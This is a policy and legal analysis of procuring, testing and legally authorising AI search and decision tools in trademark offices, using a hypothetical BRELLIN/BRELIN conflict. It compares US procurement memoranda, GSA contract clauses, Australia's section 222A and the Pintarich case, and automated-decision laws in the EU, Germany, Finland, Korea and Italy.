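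The two memoranda differ somewhat on who may hold the test data. M-25-21 allows agencies to send it to the vendor but warns them to make sure that vendors have not trained their systems on it. Under the stricter M-25-22, the vendor should not have access to the data when an agency carries out an independent evaluation. A vendor that has seen the 1,000 pairs can tune the tool to find them, which makes the score a poor guide to how the tool will handle new applications. An office should therefore run the queries itself. If only the vendor can run the test, the office can send the later marks without the answers and use fresh pairs the next time. M-25-22 allows vendors to do the testing where that is most appropriate, but the agency must watch closely and get results detailed enough to verify or reproduce, if practicable.

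An acceptance test repeats the prototype's test on the installed system, with the office's own settings and full register, before the office pays or lets examiners rely on the results. The prototype may have searched only a small, clean sample. Federal agencies must already issue a security authorisation before a system starts operating, so an office could sensibly run its accuracy test at the same time.

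### Data, ownership and dependence

An office can give a supplier a lot of valuable data without noticing. Under M-25-22, contracts must permanently bar the supplier from using non-public agency inputs and the resulting outputs to train publicly or commercially available AI, unless the agency explicitly consents. The ban does less in trademark work than it might elsewhere, because anyone can train a model on the public register. It protects information the public can't see about which searches examiners ran, which results they dismissed and how they corrected a draft.

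Those corrections may be worth more than the register. Each time an examiner corrects the design code for an image, such as a sheaf of wheat, the office pays for expert labelling. In M-25-21, Vought advised agencies to treat cleaned and labelled data as a critical asset and to keep the rights to improvements. If the contract leaves the corrections with the supplier, the next supplier has to start without them, and the office may keep a mediocre tool because switching would cost too much.

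Buyers call this dependence vendor lock-in. To guard against it, M-25-22 suggests contract terms that include transfer of knowledge, data and models in a form another supplier can use, rights to code and models produced under the contract, and clear prices. The agency also has to make sure that it keeps access to the parts needed to operate and monitor a system for as long as it needs them. A trademark office may need them for a long time. If a court asks in three years why the office refused BRELLIN, the search records must still be readable, even if the office has changed suppliers twice.

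### Monitoring, changes and exit

A test result applies to one version of a system, and suppliers replace versions often. Under M-25-22, contracts must let agencies monitor and evaluate performance regularly, for example every quarter or every six months. Vought only encouraged agencies to require that a new version meet a performance standard before it is put into use, or that the supplier restore the old version if the new one falls short. He suggested that agencies consider requiring advance notice of new features. An office that wants these optional protections has to negotiate for them.

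An average score is not enough to approve a new version. If recall rises from 95% to 96% on the 1,000 test pairs, the new version may have found 30 conflicts that the old one missed but lost 20 that the old one found, possibly including BRELIN. Comparing the two versions pair by pair shows which conflicts were lost, and examiners can then look for a pattern, such as trouble with missing double letters.

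The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs large purchasing programmes for the federal government, has since written more detailed terms for large language models. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered AI capabilities in general. After industry objected, the agency published a draft in June limited to large language models. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency received more than 75 comments over the summer and released the clause at the end of September. The clause became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. It is formally a deviation from GSA's purchasing regulation, so it is already in force although ordinary rulemaking is still to come.

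The clause applies where a language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley. The clause would cover a chatbot or a tool that drafts refusals, but not an image search that only compares shapes, although a missed logo can harm an applicant as much as a bad draft. Because the clause is part of the GSA's own regulation, an office that runs a separate competition, a possibility raised in the USPTO's April notices, may have to add the terms itself.

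Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a technology writer's account of the final text, picks out the terms most useful for checking a system over time:

- Before replacing a model, the contractor must make reasonable efforts to give the agency access to the old and new models together, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.
- The contractor must report a material change that degrades performance or weakens safeguards within seven days of identifying it. The report covers the purpose of the change, how the contractor evaluated it and what harm it found.
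- The government can run its own automated tests on the system as its staff actually use it.
- For agents, the contractor must supply a summary of recorded steps, sources and choices of model, to the extent that the system records them.
- At the end of the contract, the contractor must delete government data and custom developments, including tuned models and backups, and document the deletion.

Several of these terms are weaker than they first appear. As Zava points out, "reasonable efforts" does not guarantee access. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, by which time examiners may have used the degraded version for weeks. A summary of an agent's steps also does not reveal why the model preferred one conclusion, and the clause itself describes the summary as "not a faithful explanation of the model's internal reasoning". The summary would still be enough to show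 that an agent never searched for BRELIN, which an appeal body would probably want to know first.

Many suppliers build on a model that another company runs, so they can't keep it available themselves. In that case the contractor only has to pass on the model company's notice within five business days and make best efforts to provide access to the successor. Zava gives a current example. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic told developers that it would retire one of its Claude models on 30 November, 61 days later. An office could evaluate the replacement in that time if its test cases were ready, but probably not if it first had to collect them.

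The final clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft allowed suspension only for unresolved performance problems. The wider power is useful only if examiners can keep working without the tool, so an office should keep its older search system or at least the skills to search manually.

Much of the public argument over the clause concerned politics. A July 2025 executive order requires agencies to buy language models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and in December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget told agencies how to put the order into contracts (memorandum M-26-04). The GSA removed most of that language from its final clause. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman as saying the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was. The government kept a right to test models for "unsolicited ideological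 content", a phrase that Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, found hard to interpret. A trademark office has little use for that test, but it can make more use of the contractors' duty to make reasonable efforts to have the model put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, for instance when the evidence of a bakery's earlier use is incomplete.

### Model terms outside the United States

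Other governments also offer buyers standard terms, with different priorities. The European Commission's community of public buyers published updated model contractual clauses in March 2025, with a full version for systems that the EU AI Act treats as high-risk and a light version for others. The clauses cover risk management, documentation, record-keeping and human oversight, and the full version requires the supplier to help the buyer explain an individual result to the person affected. Buyers attach the clauses to an ordinary contract, which must still cover payment, liability and acceptance.

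Canada has the broadest access requirement. Its Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires federal departments to keep the right to examine and test proprietary components, including earlier released versions, when an audit, investigation or court case requires it. Access to earlier versions is important because testing the current version would not show a court how last year's version treated an application. The two Vought memoranda place no equivalent general duty on American agencies.

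The remaining three countries focus more on preparation and disclosure. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for AI systems that an agency buys and for AI that a seller uses while providing another service. British procurement guidance of 2025 suggests questions that make bidders disclose their use of AI. Japan's Digital Agency issued a guideline on generative AI in May 2025 with checklists for procurement and contracts. Checklists help a small office that has never bought such a system, but they give it no rights against a supplier until the answers become contract terms.

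### Secrecy and the cost to suppliers

Suppliers have good reasons to resist disclosure. A competitor could copy a search method from its documentation, and a company that sells the same product to many customers doesn't want one buyer to own the improvements. The public also has a reason to keep fraud detection methods secret, since impostors would adjust their filings if they knew what triggers a flag. The GSA accepted part of this argument. According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the June draft exempts trade secrets from the documentation duties and protects material that a contractor had before the contract.

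An office can get most of what it needs while the vendor keeps its code secret. It can still test recall, record search results and compare versions. The vendor should tell the office which version is in use, that version's known weaknesses and the test results. Under M-25-22, a contract cannot bar an agency from sharing a vendor's test methods and results internally. This helps examiners and managers but gives an applicant such as the bakery no information. Whether trade secrecy can defeat an applicant's right to an explanation is a separate legal question. For the rare dispute that depends on the model itself, the contract can allow an independent expert to inspect it in confidence.

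Cost is the stronger objection, especially for small firms. The suppliers' coalition CGP (2026) argued in its comments on the GSA's first draft that unnecessarily burdensome requirements drive companies out of the government market and leave agencies less secure. The contractors' association PSC (2026) welcomed the June revisions but still asked for a phased timetable and lighter compliance duties. Some complaints about burden come from large companies. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had major objections.

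Fixed costs are a particular problem for small firms. If a set of documents and audits costs $100,000 (an invented figure), it takes up a quarter of a $400,000 contract but only 1% of a $10 million one. Some of the heaviest costs may have little to do with accountability. Both the search request and the quality review request called for FedRAMP certification, though according to Govly the quality review request also accepted products still in the process of getting it. Suppliers had to pay the whole cost of responding to the June 2025 request.

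An office can lower the burden on suppliers without giving up its ability to check their systems. It can build the test set and host the tests itself, so that the supplier only has to provide access. It can ask for automatic search records from the start, which is much cheaper than reconstructing them later. It can also require a full audit only for tools that propose or draft refusals. The GSA moved partly in this direction when it narrowed the duties that contractors must pass down, so that they apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. It also capped a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the order concerned.

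### Terms for the BRELLIN search tool

For a tool that searches words and logos and leaves the decision to an examiner, the main contract terms could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and an office should set its own after testing how well its current search performs.

| Subject | Outline of the term | Use in a dispute over BRELLIN |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | On the office's hidden test set, the tool places 95% of known conflicts in the first 100 results, with separate minimums for spelling, sound, meaning and images. The office pays after the tool passes. | Shows how often the tool misses marks like BRELIN |
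| Records | The tool saves each query, its settings, the date, the version, the date of the register copy and the ranked results. The office owns these records. | Shows whether BRELIN was on the list |
| Explanation | Each result shows which comparison produced it. The supplier helps the office explain a disputed search. | Shows that spelling or sound, for example, connected the two marks |
| Human control | Examiners can change the query, read past the first 100 results and add marks found elsewhere. The tool cannot close a search. | Leaves the examiner other ways to find BRELIN |
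| New versions | The office gets both versions for 30 days and must approve the change in writing. The supplier restores the old version if the new one fails. | Catches a version that has stopped finding BRELIN |
| Faults | The supplier reports a fault within three working days, identifies the affected searches and repeats them free of charge. | Puts BRELLIN on a list of files to re-examine |
| Data | The supplier may not train other products on queries, results or corrections without written permission. | Keeps examiners' unpublished work on the file out of other products |
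| Inspection | Auditors, or an expert whom a tribunal appoints, can examine the system in confidence, including the version used at the time. | Allows a closer look if the records don't settle the matter |
| Exit | The supplier hands over records and corrections in an open format, helps with the transfer and then deletes its copies. | Keeps the search available for a later appeal |

The term on faults goes beyond the GSA's clause, which requires notice of a harmful change but, on Zava's account, no list of the decisions the change may have affected. An office needs that list to correct mistakes. If a supplier discovers eleven months after BRELLIN was registered that its tool had been ignoring double letters, an office bound by Australia's 12-month limit for proposing revocation has a few weeks to find BRELLIN among all the marks it registered in that period. If the searches were saved, the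 supplier can rerun the affected ones and produce a short list. Otherwise, the office would have to search the register again for every mark it accepted, or wait for owners like BRELIN's to complain.

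## Whether the law lets a computer decide

A contract can make a search tool reliable and open to inspection, but it can't give the tool authority to accept or refuse a trademark. That authority comes from statute, which usually gives it to a person, such as the registrar in Australia or an examiner in the European Union. The registrar can delegate the work to staff, but a program doesn't count as staff. If the statute doesn't mention computers and no official considered the letter about BRELLIN, a court might hold the letter invalid because the person with the power to decide never used it. Or the office might disown the letter, arguing that a program produced it and nobody made a decision.

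The first objection helps the bakery if a program refused its mark, since the application is then still undecided. The second could hurt the bakery if the program accepted the mark, because the bakery may already have ordered packaging, relying on the letter. An Australian taxpayer was once in almost the same position.

### The Pintarich case

In November 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office $1,156,787.72, of which about $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive the interest. An officer agreed by telephone to give Pintarich more time to pay the tax itself and said the office would consider the interest separately. The officer then typed some details into a template for bulk letters and did not read the resulting letter before it went out. According to the letter, the office would accept a lump sum of $839,115.43 that included an estimate of the interest.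 Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid by the deadline. In May 2016 the office decided to waive only part of the interest. He went to court, arguing that the office had already waived nearly all of it in the letter and could not decide the same question twice.

AUSPUBLAW's *Automated Processes and Administrative Law* (2018) recounts that the first judge found the letter did not purport to communicate a decision about the interest. On appeal, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), all three judges thought the natural reading of the letter favoured Pintarich, but Justices Moshinsky and Derrington still ruled against him. They held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward expression of it. The officer had reached no conclusion about the interest, and he mistakenly believed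 that he lacked authority to waive so large a sum. The office had therefore made no decision in 2014, despite its letter.

The majority took this two-part test from a refugee case about when a tribunal's decision became final. Nobody in that case doubted that the tribunal member had thought about the matter. Justice Kerr, dissenting, did not think the test suited a dispute about whether anyone had made a decision. He would have asked whether the officer's conduct was within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would take the letter for a decision. In his view, an officer who dictates a letter, gets back the wrong text and signs it unread has still made a decision. He described the expectation of a human mental process as "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past".

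Kerr's approach gives agencies the better incentive. Under the majority's test, an agency can disown a letter by showing that its officer wasn't thinking about the subject, and the agency holds most of the evidence on that point. The majority accepted that the result might seem unfair but expected such cases to be rare. Kerr doubted it, given how much agencies now rely on automated systems. An attempt to take the case to the High Court failed, and Legalwise Seminars' *Automated ATO ‘decision’ letter generates uncertainty after High Court bid fails* warned that the tax commissioner could now use the same argument about other automated letters. *Deliberation and automation* uses the case to argue for a more flexible and modern reading of the word "decision".

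*Pintarich* doesn't make every automated decision void. The case concerned an officer who misused a template, and the majority accepted that their general test might not fit every issue. Huggins (2021) notes that scholars still disagree about how well automated decisions fit administrative law. But both an office that automates without clear authority and the people who rely on its letters take a risk.

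### Australia's deeming provision

The Australian Parliament's *Intellectual Property Laws Amendment (Productivity Commission Response Part 1 and Other Measures)* (2018) added section 222A to the *Trade Marks Act 1995*, with effect from 25 August 2018. Subsection (1) lets the registrar arrange for computer programs "under the Registrar's control" to make decisions, exercise powers and carry out duties that the act gives to the registrar, and to take any related steps.

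Subsection (2) treats the registrar as having done whatever a program does under such an arrangement. Lawyers call this deeming, because the law treats something as having happened whether or not it did. The same act put almost identical provisions into section 223A of the *Patents Act 1990*, section 135A of the *Designs Act 2003* and section 76B of the *Plant Breeder's Rights Act 1994*. Kerr had pointed to section 66 of the *Business Names Registration Act 2011* as an existing example of a law that treats a computer's decision as the agency's.

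If a program accepts BRELLIN under section 222A, the registrar has accepted it, so the office can't later tell the bakery that nobody decided. The office has a separate power to replace a decision it finds to be incorrect, but using that power means admitting that a decision was made.

However, the provision covers only programs that run under an arrangement the registrar has made. Suppose an examiner means to ask the bakery for more evidence but picks the wrong template and sends an acceptance. If no arrangement covers the template system, the office may still be able to use the argument from *Pintarich*. Decision support could therefore leave the bakery with less certainty than full automation would.

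The program must also be under the registrar's control, a phrase that section 222A does not define. An office that chooses a program, sets its rules and can switch it off has control in any ordinary sense. Control is less clear if a supplier can change the model without telling the office. A contract term that requires written approval of new versions would protect accuracy and also help to show that the registrar had control when the program decided.

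A refusal raises a further difficulty, because the registrar must first be satisfied that a ground for rejection exists. Section 222A deems the registrar to have made the decision, but doesn't expressly deem the registrar to have been satisfied. A court would probably read the section as covering both, because otherwise the power to automate would be useless for much of the Act. Even so, the program must apply the Act's test, which is whether BRELLIN is likely to deceive or cause confusion. It would fail to do so if it refused every mark that is one letter away from an earlier one. The bakery could challenge such a refusal just as it could if an examiner had used the same shortcut. It could also object if the program gave it no opportunity to be heard.

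### How Australia dropped its list of permitted decisions

Section 222A is much broader than the proposal that led to it. IP Australia's *Public Consultation* (2015) began with a small inefficiency. When someone asked for a long extension of time on a design, an official considered the request and advertised it. If nobody objected, an official had to reopen the file to grant it. The agency considered leaving the law alone, or rewording it so that it no longer assigned such routine steps to an official. It preferred to authorise computer programs to take simple steps that involved no discretion and would be listed in regulations.

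IP Australia also proposed four safeguards:

- The decision-maker controls the automated process.
- The decision-maker or a delegate can override it.
- Officials can still take the same step without it.
- Administrative or judicial review remains available where appropriate.

Its examples included issuing certificates, renewing and cancelling rights, and registering unopposed trademarks. Under this plan, a program could have registered BRELLIN when the opposition period ended, but an examiner would already have decided whether BRELIN prevented its registration. Any addition to the list would have required consultation and approval by the minister and the Federal Executive Council, which formally approves regulations.

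A year later, IP Australia's *Exposure Draft of the Intellectual Property Laws Amendment Bill 2017* (2016) kept the list but moved it from regulations to a separate legislative instrument. According to the draft memorandum, this would give users certainty while letting the agency update the list as necessary.

The 2018 act has no list. Patentology's *Computerised Decision-Making* (2018) quotes the official explanation that computing was improving so fast that Parliament would have to keep amending any list. This explanation is weak because the 2016 draft had already solved that problem by putting the list in an instrument that the agency could update. Three public submissions on the last draft, in late 2017, dealt with computerised decisions. They asked for limits on what the agency could automate and for an extra right to be heard. IP Australia rejected both requests and promised an internal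 governance framework. It argued that people could use their existing rights of appeal, since the law would treat every computer decision as the registrar's own.

Parliament does not seem to have looked at the point closely. According to IPwars' *PC Implementation 1 Bill To Be Passed* (2018), the Senate committee that examined the bill received submissions only on parallel imports and plant breeder's rights, and backed the bill unanimously.

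IP Australia probably intended to automate only simple decisions, but the section doesn't bind a later registrar to that intention. As Patentology observed, the section is wide enough to let a program issue examination reports. AJ Park pointed out that a case can look simple at first and turn out to be complex, a practical problem that a list would not have solved either. For example, an unopposed application is simple until a late letter arrives from the owner of BRELIN, and the program needs some way to detect the letter and stop.

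A government department that wanted a power like section 222A today would face harder questions. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, tells departments in its *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (last updated March 2026) that a system needs express legislative authority to make a decision under an act, and that the provision must define which decisions it covers. The note lists granting a licence as a typical decision involving judgment, for which the department should first consult the Attorney-General's Department. Senate committees will also check whether a system might apply fixed criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration.

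The note supports the 2018 approach to responsibility. It says the law must nominate a natural person, by position or title, who has ultimate responsibility, and OPC says drafters typically do this with a deeming provision. Oddly, the note also allows the nominee to be a body with its own legal personality, which is not a natural person. The note guides the drafting of new laws and does not change section 222A.

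A general Australian law might change that. A royal commission called for a consistent legal framework after Robodebt, an automated scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025) summarises a public consultation that ran from November 2024 to January 2025. The government then assigned the Attorney-General to develop the framework (Pollock, *Govt to develop framework regulating the use of ADM within federal agencies*, 2026). On 7 September 2026, Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill, which she describes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would make transparency, human oversight and review rights mandatory, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*, but private members' bills seldom pass without government support.

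Parliament has continued to authorise automation one scheme at a time. The Parliamentary Library's *National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026) describes a bill that permits automated administrative decisions in the disability insurance scheme. Parliament has since passed the bill.

### Laws that exclude discretion

Germany, Finland and South Korea have general laws on automated decisions, each of which limits the kind of decision a machine may make alone.

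Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, in force since 2017, allows a fully automated decision only if another legal provision permits it and the authority has neither discretion nor a "margin of assessment". Discretion is a choice about what to do once the legal conditions are met. A margin of assessment is room for the authority to make its own evaluation of a vague legal term, and the courts review that evaluation only in part. Section 24 also requires an authority using automated equipment to consider relevant facts that a party supplies and that the automatic process would miss.

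The second condition excludes discretion, but not necessarily difficult decisions. Deciding whether a mark is distinctive takes judgment, but German courts can review the answer in full, and the trademark office must register a mark that meets the requirements for registration. The office therefore has little or no discretion in the German legal sense, even when the question is hard.

Section 35a does not apply to the German trademark office, because the Administrative Procedure Act exempts proceedings before that office. Section 56 of the Trade Mark Act assigns examination to a member of the office's staff. The office also doesn't normally refuse an application on its own initiative because of an earlier mark, so the owner of BRELIN would have to oppose BRELLIN.

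Since 1 May 2023, section 53e of Finland's Administrative Procedure Act has allowed an authority to decide a matter automatically if it has determined in advance that nothing in the matter requires case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, an examiner could compare BRELLIN with BRELIN and record that they conflict, and software could then issue the refusal. The decision must follow processing rules that people wrote beforehand, so a trained model cannot decide a matter alone using its own criteria. The authority must also adopt a formal deployment decision, like those that PRH, the Finnish registration office, publishes.

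Finland reformed its law partly to clarify who is responsible for automated decisions. The constitution makes officials personally answerable for the lawfulness of their official acts, and parliament's constitutional law committee had objected that automated decisions left it unclear which official was answerable. The new law makes officials responsible for the rules and for putting the system into use. It is reasonable to look for human judgment there, because somebody decided what the program should do.

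Article 20 of South Korea's 2021 General Act on Public Administration lets an authority act through a fully automated system where a statute provides for it, unless the decision involves discretion. It expressly includes systems that use AI, so it is more open to trained models than the Finnish law. But the Korean Trademark Act has the head of the office assign examination to an examiner, which is not the statutory permission Article 20 requires. Even if the legislature granted that permission, an examiner who finds a ground for refusal has to refuse, so Korean lawyers would face much the same question as German ones about whether judging similarity counts as discretion.

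### Laws that keep a person in the text

American trademark law has no equivalent of section 222A. Under section 12 of the Lanham Act (15 U.S.C. 1062), the federal trademark statute of 1946, the director of the USPTO must refer an application to "the examiner in charge of the registration of marks", who "shall cause an examination to be made". If the applicant appears to be entitled to registration, the director has the mark published for opposition. If not, the examiner must notify the applicant and give reasons.

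An examiner can cause an examination without carrying it out, so this wording leaves plenty of room for software. It leaves much less room for a process in which an application never reaches an examiner. A refusal is harder still to automate, because under the statute the examiner notifies the applicant. The USPTO might appoint one official as the examiner in charge and argue that this official "caused" every examination the software performed. The statute's reference to a single examiner gives the argument some support, since Congress can't have expected one person to read every application. But that would be a bold reading of a law that mentions no other way to examine a mark, and the USPTO would be safer asking Congress for authority.

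The Patent Act's wording would allow fully automatic examination more easily than the trademark statute's. Under 35 U.S.C. 131, the director "shall cause an examination to be made", and the section doesn't mention an examiner. A patent is usually far harder to examine than a trademark, however. Both statutes predate any software that could do the work, so their wording is poor evidence of what Congress would want now.

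EU trademark law is more explicit. Article 160 of the EU Trade Mark Regulation (2017/1001) makes an examiner responsible for decisions on applications. Under Article 94, every decision, communication or notice must identify the department, name the officials responsible, and carry their signature or a seal. An automatic refusal with an examiner's name printed on it would comply with Article 94, but not with Article 160 unless the examiner had taken the decision. As in Germany, the EUIPO refuses an application over an earlier mark only if that mark's owner opposes it, and an Opposition Division decides the opposition.

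The European Patent Office, which is not an EU body and does not handle trademarks, has a rule that covers documents produced by computer. Rule 113 of the regulations under the European Patent Convention normally requires the office's documents to carry the signature and name of the responsible employee. If the employee uses a computer to produce the document, a seal may replace the signature. If a computer produces the document automatically, the office can omit the name as well. This makes sense for a reminder about an unpaid fee, but it doesn't authorise a computer to refuse a patent, because Article 18 of the Convention gives that decision to an Examining Division, which normally has three technical examiners.

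Italy has the firmest rule. Article 14 of Law 132/2025, in force since 10 October 2025, lets public bodies use AI only to support their decisions. A person keeps the power to decide and remains solely responsible for any measure or procedure in which the body used AI. An AI system therefore can't decide by itself whether to accept or refuse BRELLIN. The law uses the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system, which generally excludes software that only follows rules people wrote. A simple program that renews trademarks would therefore probably fall outside Article 14, and its legality would depend on other law.

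The word "solely" protects applicants against an official who blames the software, but it could also be unfair to the official. An examiner in Rome may have had no part in choosing the system, no access to its test results and no time to repeat its work. If the system leaves out an earlier mark because a manager approved a bad update, most people would hold the manager responsible too. Article 14 requires public bodies to take technical, organisational and training measures, which may make managers responsible as well, but its sentence on responsibility refers to the person who decides.

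### BRELLIN under each law

The following table assumes that an AI system compares the marks, that BRELIN is already on the local register, and that no official looks at the case. It gives the most likely reading of each text, but a court could disagree.

| Place | Automatic acceptance | Automatic refusal because of BRELIN |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | Yes, under an arrangement made by the registrar | Yes, but open to challenge if the program applied the wrong test or the bakery had no chance to be heard |
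| Germany | No. The Trade Mark Act gives examination to a member of staff | No. BRELIN's owner must oppose |
| Finland | No. A trained model can't supply the criteria | No, unless an official has first assessed the conflict |
| South Korea | No, without a statute that permits it | No, for the same reason |
| United States | Doubtful, since an examiner must cause the examination | More doubtful, since the examiner must also notify the applicant |
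| European Union | No. An examiner is responsible for the decision | No. BRELIN's owner must oppose, and the Opposition Division decides |
| Italy | No. AI may only support a person's decision | No. BRELIN's owner must oppose, and a person must decide |

Even with fixed-rule software, Finnish law would let a computer accept applications only if the office could define in advance a group of them that needs no individual assessment. That would be difficult for new marks, because someone has to judge whether each one is distinctive. Renewals are a much better candidate.

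### Whether deeming preserves responsibility

The case for deeming a program's decision to be the registrar's starts with how large offices already work. Delegates decide applications in the registrar's name, and the registrar answers for how they are recruited, trained and supervised. Section 222A extends this arrangement to programs. The bakery knows whose decision to appeal without having to find out whether a person or a program handled the file. The office can't blame the supplier or claim that its letter wasn't a decision. Deeming also places responsibility on the official who can choose, test and switch off the program, whereas a rule that names the examiner may put the blame on someone who can do none of those things.

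The objection is that a human delegate, such as an examiner, has to understand the legal test, can notice that a case is unusual, and can explain afterwards what mattered. If a program refuses 300 applications in a day (an invented figure), the law treats the registrar as having made 300 decisions, but the registrar may not know that any of the applications exist. Nobody can explain why BRELLIN failed without reconstructing what the program did. On this view, the registrar is responsible only in the sense of being the defendant if an applicant sues.

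Deeming protects the office as well as the applicant. After *Pintarich*, a bakery that received an automatic refusal might have argued that there was no decision because nobody had reached a conclusion. Under section 222A, the bakery can still challenge the refusal on its merits, but it can no longer object merely because no person considered the case.

Both sides are partly right. Deeming a computer's decision to be an official's settles who must answer for it and who must correct it, which is valuable, as Pintarich's experience shows, but it can't supply judgment that nobody exercised. This hardly matters for a renewal, because the judgment went into writing the rule and the individual case needs none. It is a serious problem for a refusal based on likely confusion, because the Act requires an assessment of the two particular marks on the particular goods.

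The registrar could still exercise judgment earlier, when making the arrangement. The registrar could record which decisions the program may take, which rule or model it uses, how it performed in tests and when it must pass a file to an examiner. The registrar would then have made a real decision that others could examine and criticise. Finland requires something close to this, and IP Australia's abandoned list would have achieved part of it. Section 222A requires an arrangement but does not require the registrar to publish it or give reasons for it.

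Naming an examiner on a decision does not guarantee that the examiner exercised judgment. If an EU examiner approves a drafted refusal after glancing at it for a few seconds, the decision carries the examiner's name and meets the regulation's formal requirements, but the applicant has received little more individual consideration than a program would have given.

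## Which automated decisions carry extra legal duties

Statutes that let a computer refuse a trademark rarely specify how the office must test the program, who must monitor it, or what the applicant must be told about it. Several general laws and policies add such duties, but only for decisions that cross a threshold. EU data protection law sets the threshold by whether a person took part in the decision, the EU AI Act by the system's purpose, American federal policy by how heavily the decision relies on the system's output, and Canadian policy by a points score. The same refusal of BRELLIN can therefore carry many duties in one country and none in another.

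### Decisions about individuals

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies to a decision when three things are true together:

- The decision rests solely on automated processing of personal data.
- It concerns a natural person, meaning a human being and not a company.
- It has legal effects for that person, or affects them in a similarly significant way.

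Such a decision is lawful only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. When the basis is contract or consent, the person has the right to have a human step in, give their side and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must itself include suitable safeguards.

A trademark office would have to rely on authorisation by law, because it has no contract with the bakery and consent means little when nobody else can register the mark. If an EU country copied Australia's section 222A word for word, that would probably not be enough, because the section authorises the program without protecting the applicant. The country's other trademark rules, such as a right to be heard and a right of appeal, would have to provide that protection. Article 24 of Regulation 2018/1725 applies almost the same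 rule to the EU's own bodies, including the EUIPO, but under it only EU law can give the authorisation.

An automatic refusal of BRELLIN clearly has a legal effect, so whether Article 22 applies depends on who the applicant is. The article protects a baker who trades in her own name, because she is a natural person, but not a company she has set up to run the bakery. This makes sense for a privacy law, which exists to protect people, but it is a strange way to divide trademark applicants. Two bakeries could receive the same wrong refusal from the same program, and only one could object under the GDPR.

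### When a score counts as the decision

The word "solely" seems to exclude any case in which an examiner signs the refusal. The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that exclusion on 7 December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*, case C-634/21. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor SCHUFA score. When the person asked how SCHUFA had arrived at the score, the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It argued that it only supplied information and that the bank made the decision.

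The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, there would be a gap in people's legal protection. The bank's refusal would fall outside Article 22 because an employee was involved, and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated. The court also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation must comply even if nobody complains.

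Suppose a system gives BRELLIN and BRELIN a conflict score of 93 out of 100, and the examiner refuses the application because of it. It is uncertain whether *SCHUFA* covers this refusal. The office holds both the score and the file, so the information is not split between two organisations, and the score compares two words instead of predicting how a person will behave. But the court read "decision" broadly, and an examiner may know as little about the score as the bank's employee did. The argument for applying the judgment is strongest when a supplier runs the model and keeps its workings secret.

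The outcome would also depend on what examiners do with the score. In *SCHUFA*, the German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. An office can check its own practice by counting how often examiners depart from a high score.

### Changes in Britain and proposals in the EU

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied since February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Organisations may generally take significant decisions this way if they tell the person, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

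The British law allows more automation but is clearer that a token check, such as approving forty refusals in ten minutes, is not enough. EU data protection authorities read the old wording similarly, but they had to say so in guidance. British ministers can define meaningful involvement by regulation, which could make the test stricter or weaker.

The European Commission proposed its own rewrite of Article 22 in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. According to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*, the new text would state when organisations can take solely automated decisions, for example when a contract makes them necessary. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objects that this moves Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The proposal would also amend Regulation 2018/1725. Member states were still commenting on a compromise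 text in March 2026 (Council of the EU, 2026), and the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* still treated the proposal as undecided that spring. The present wording applies until the Parliament and the Council adopt a new one.

This argument matters less to trademark applicants than to borrowers or tenants, because the contract exception matters most to banks, insurers and online platforms. An office that needs a statute to automate a refusal today would still need one under the Commission's text.

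### The AI Act's list of high-risk uses

The EU AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which for stand-alone software means systems with uses listed in Annex III. The annex covers eight areas, including employment, public benefits, law enforcement and justice. The list is exhaustive, and the Commission can add uses only within those eight areas and only if they pose comparable risks.

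Article 6 of the Act (reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya) gave the European Commission until 2 February 2026 to explain the classification with practical examples. The Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) in May. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out that even a final version will not be binding, because only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the draft is the best available indication of how regulators will read the list.

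Trademark examination is not on the list, and the nearest entries do not cover it. One covers systems that evaluate whether natural persons qualify for "essential public assistance benefits and services". The European Commission has in mind healthcare, social security and housing, which people typically apply for when they are vulnerable. The Commission excludes even tax remission, which can matter far more to a poor household than a trademark does. It also excludes systems that only assess claims from companies.

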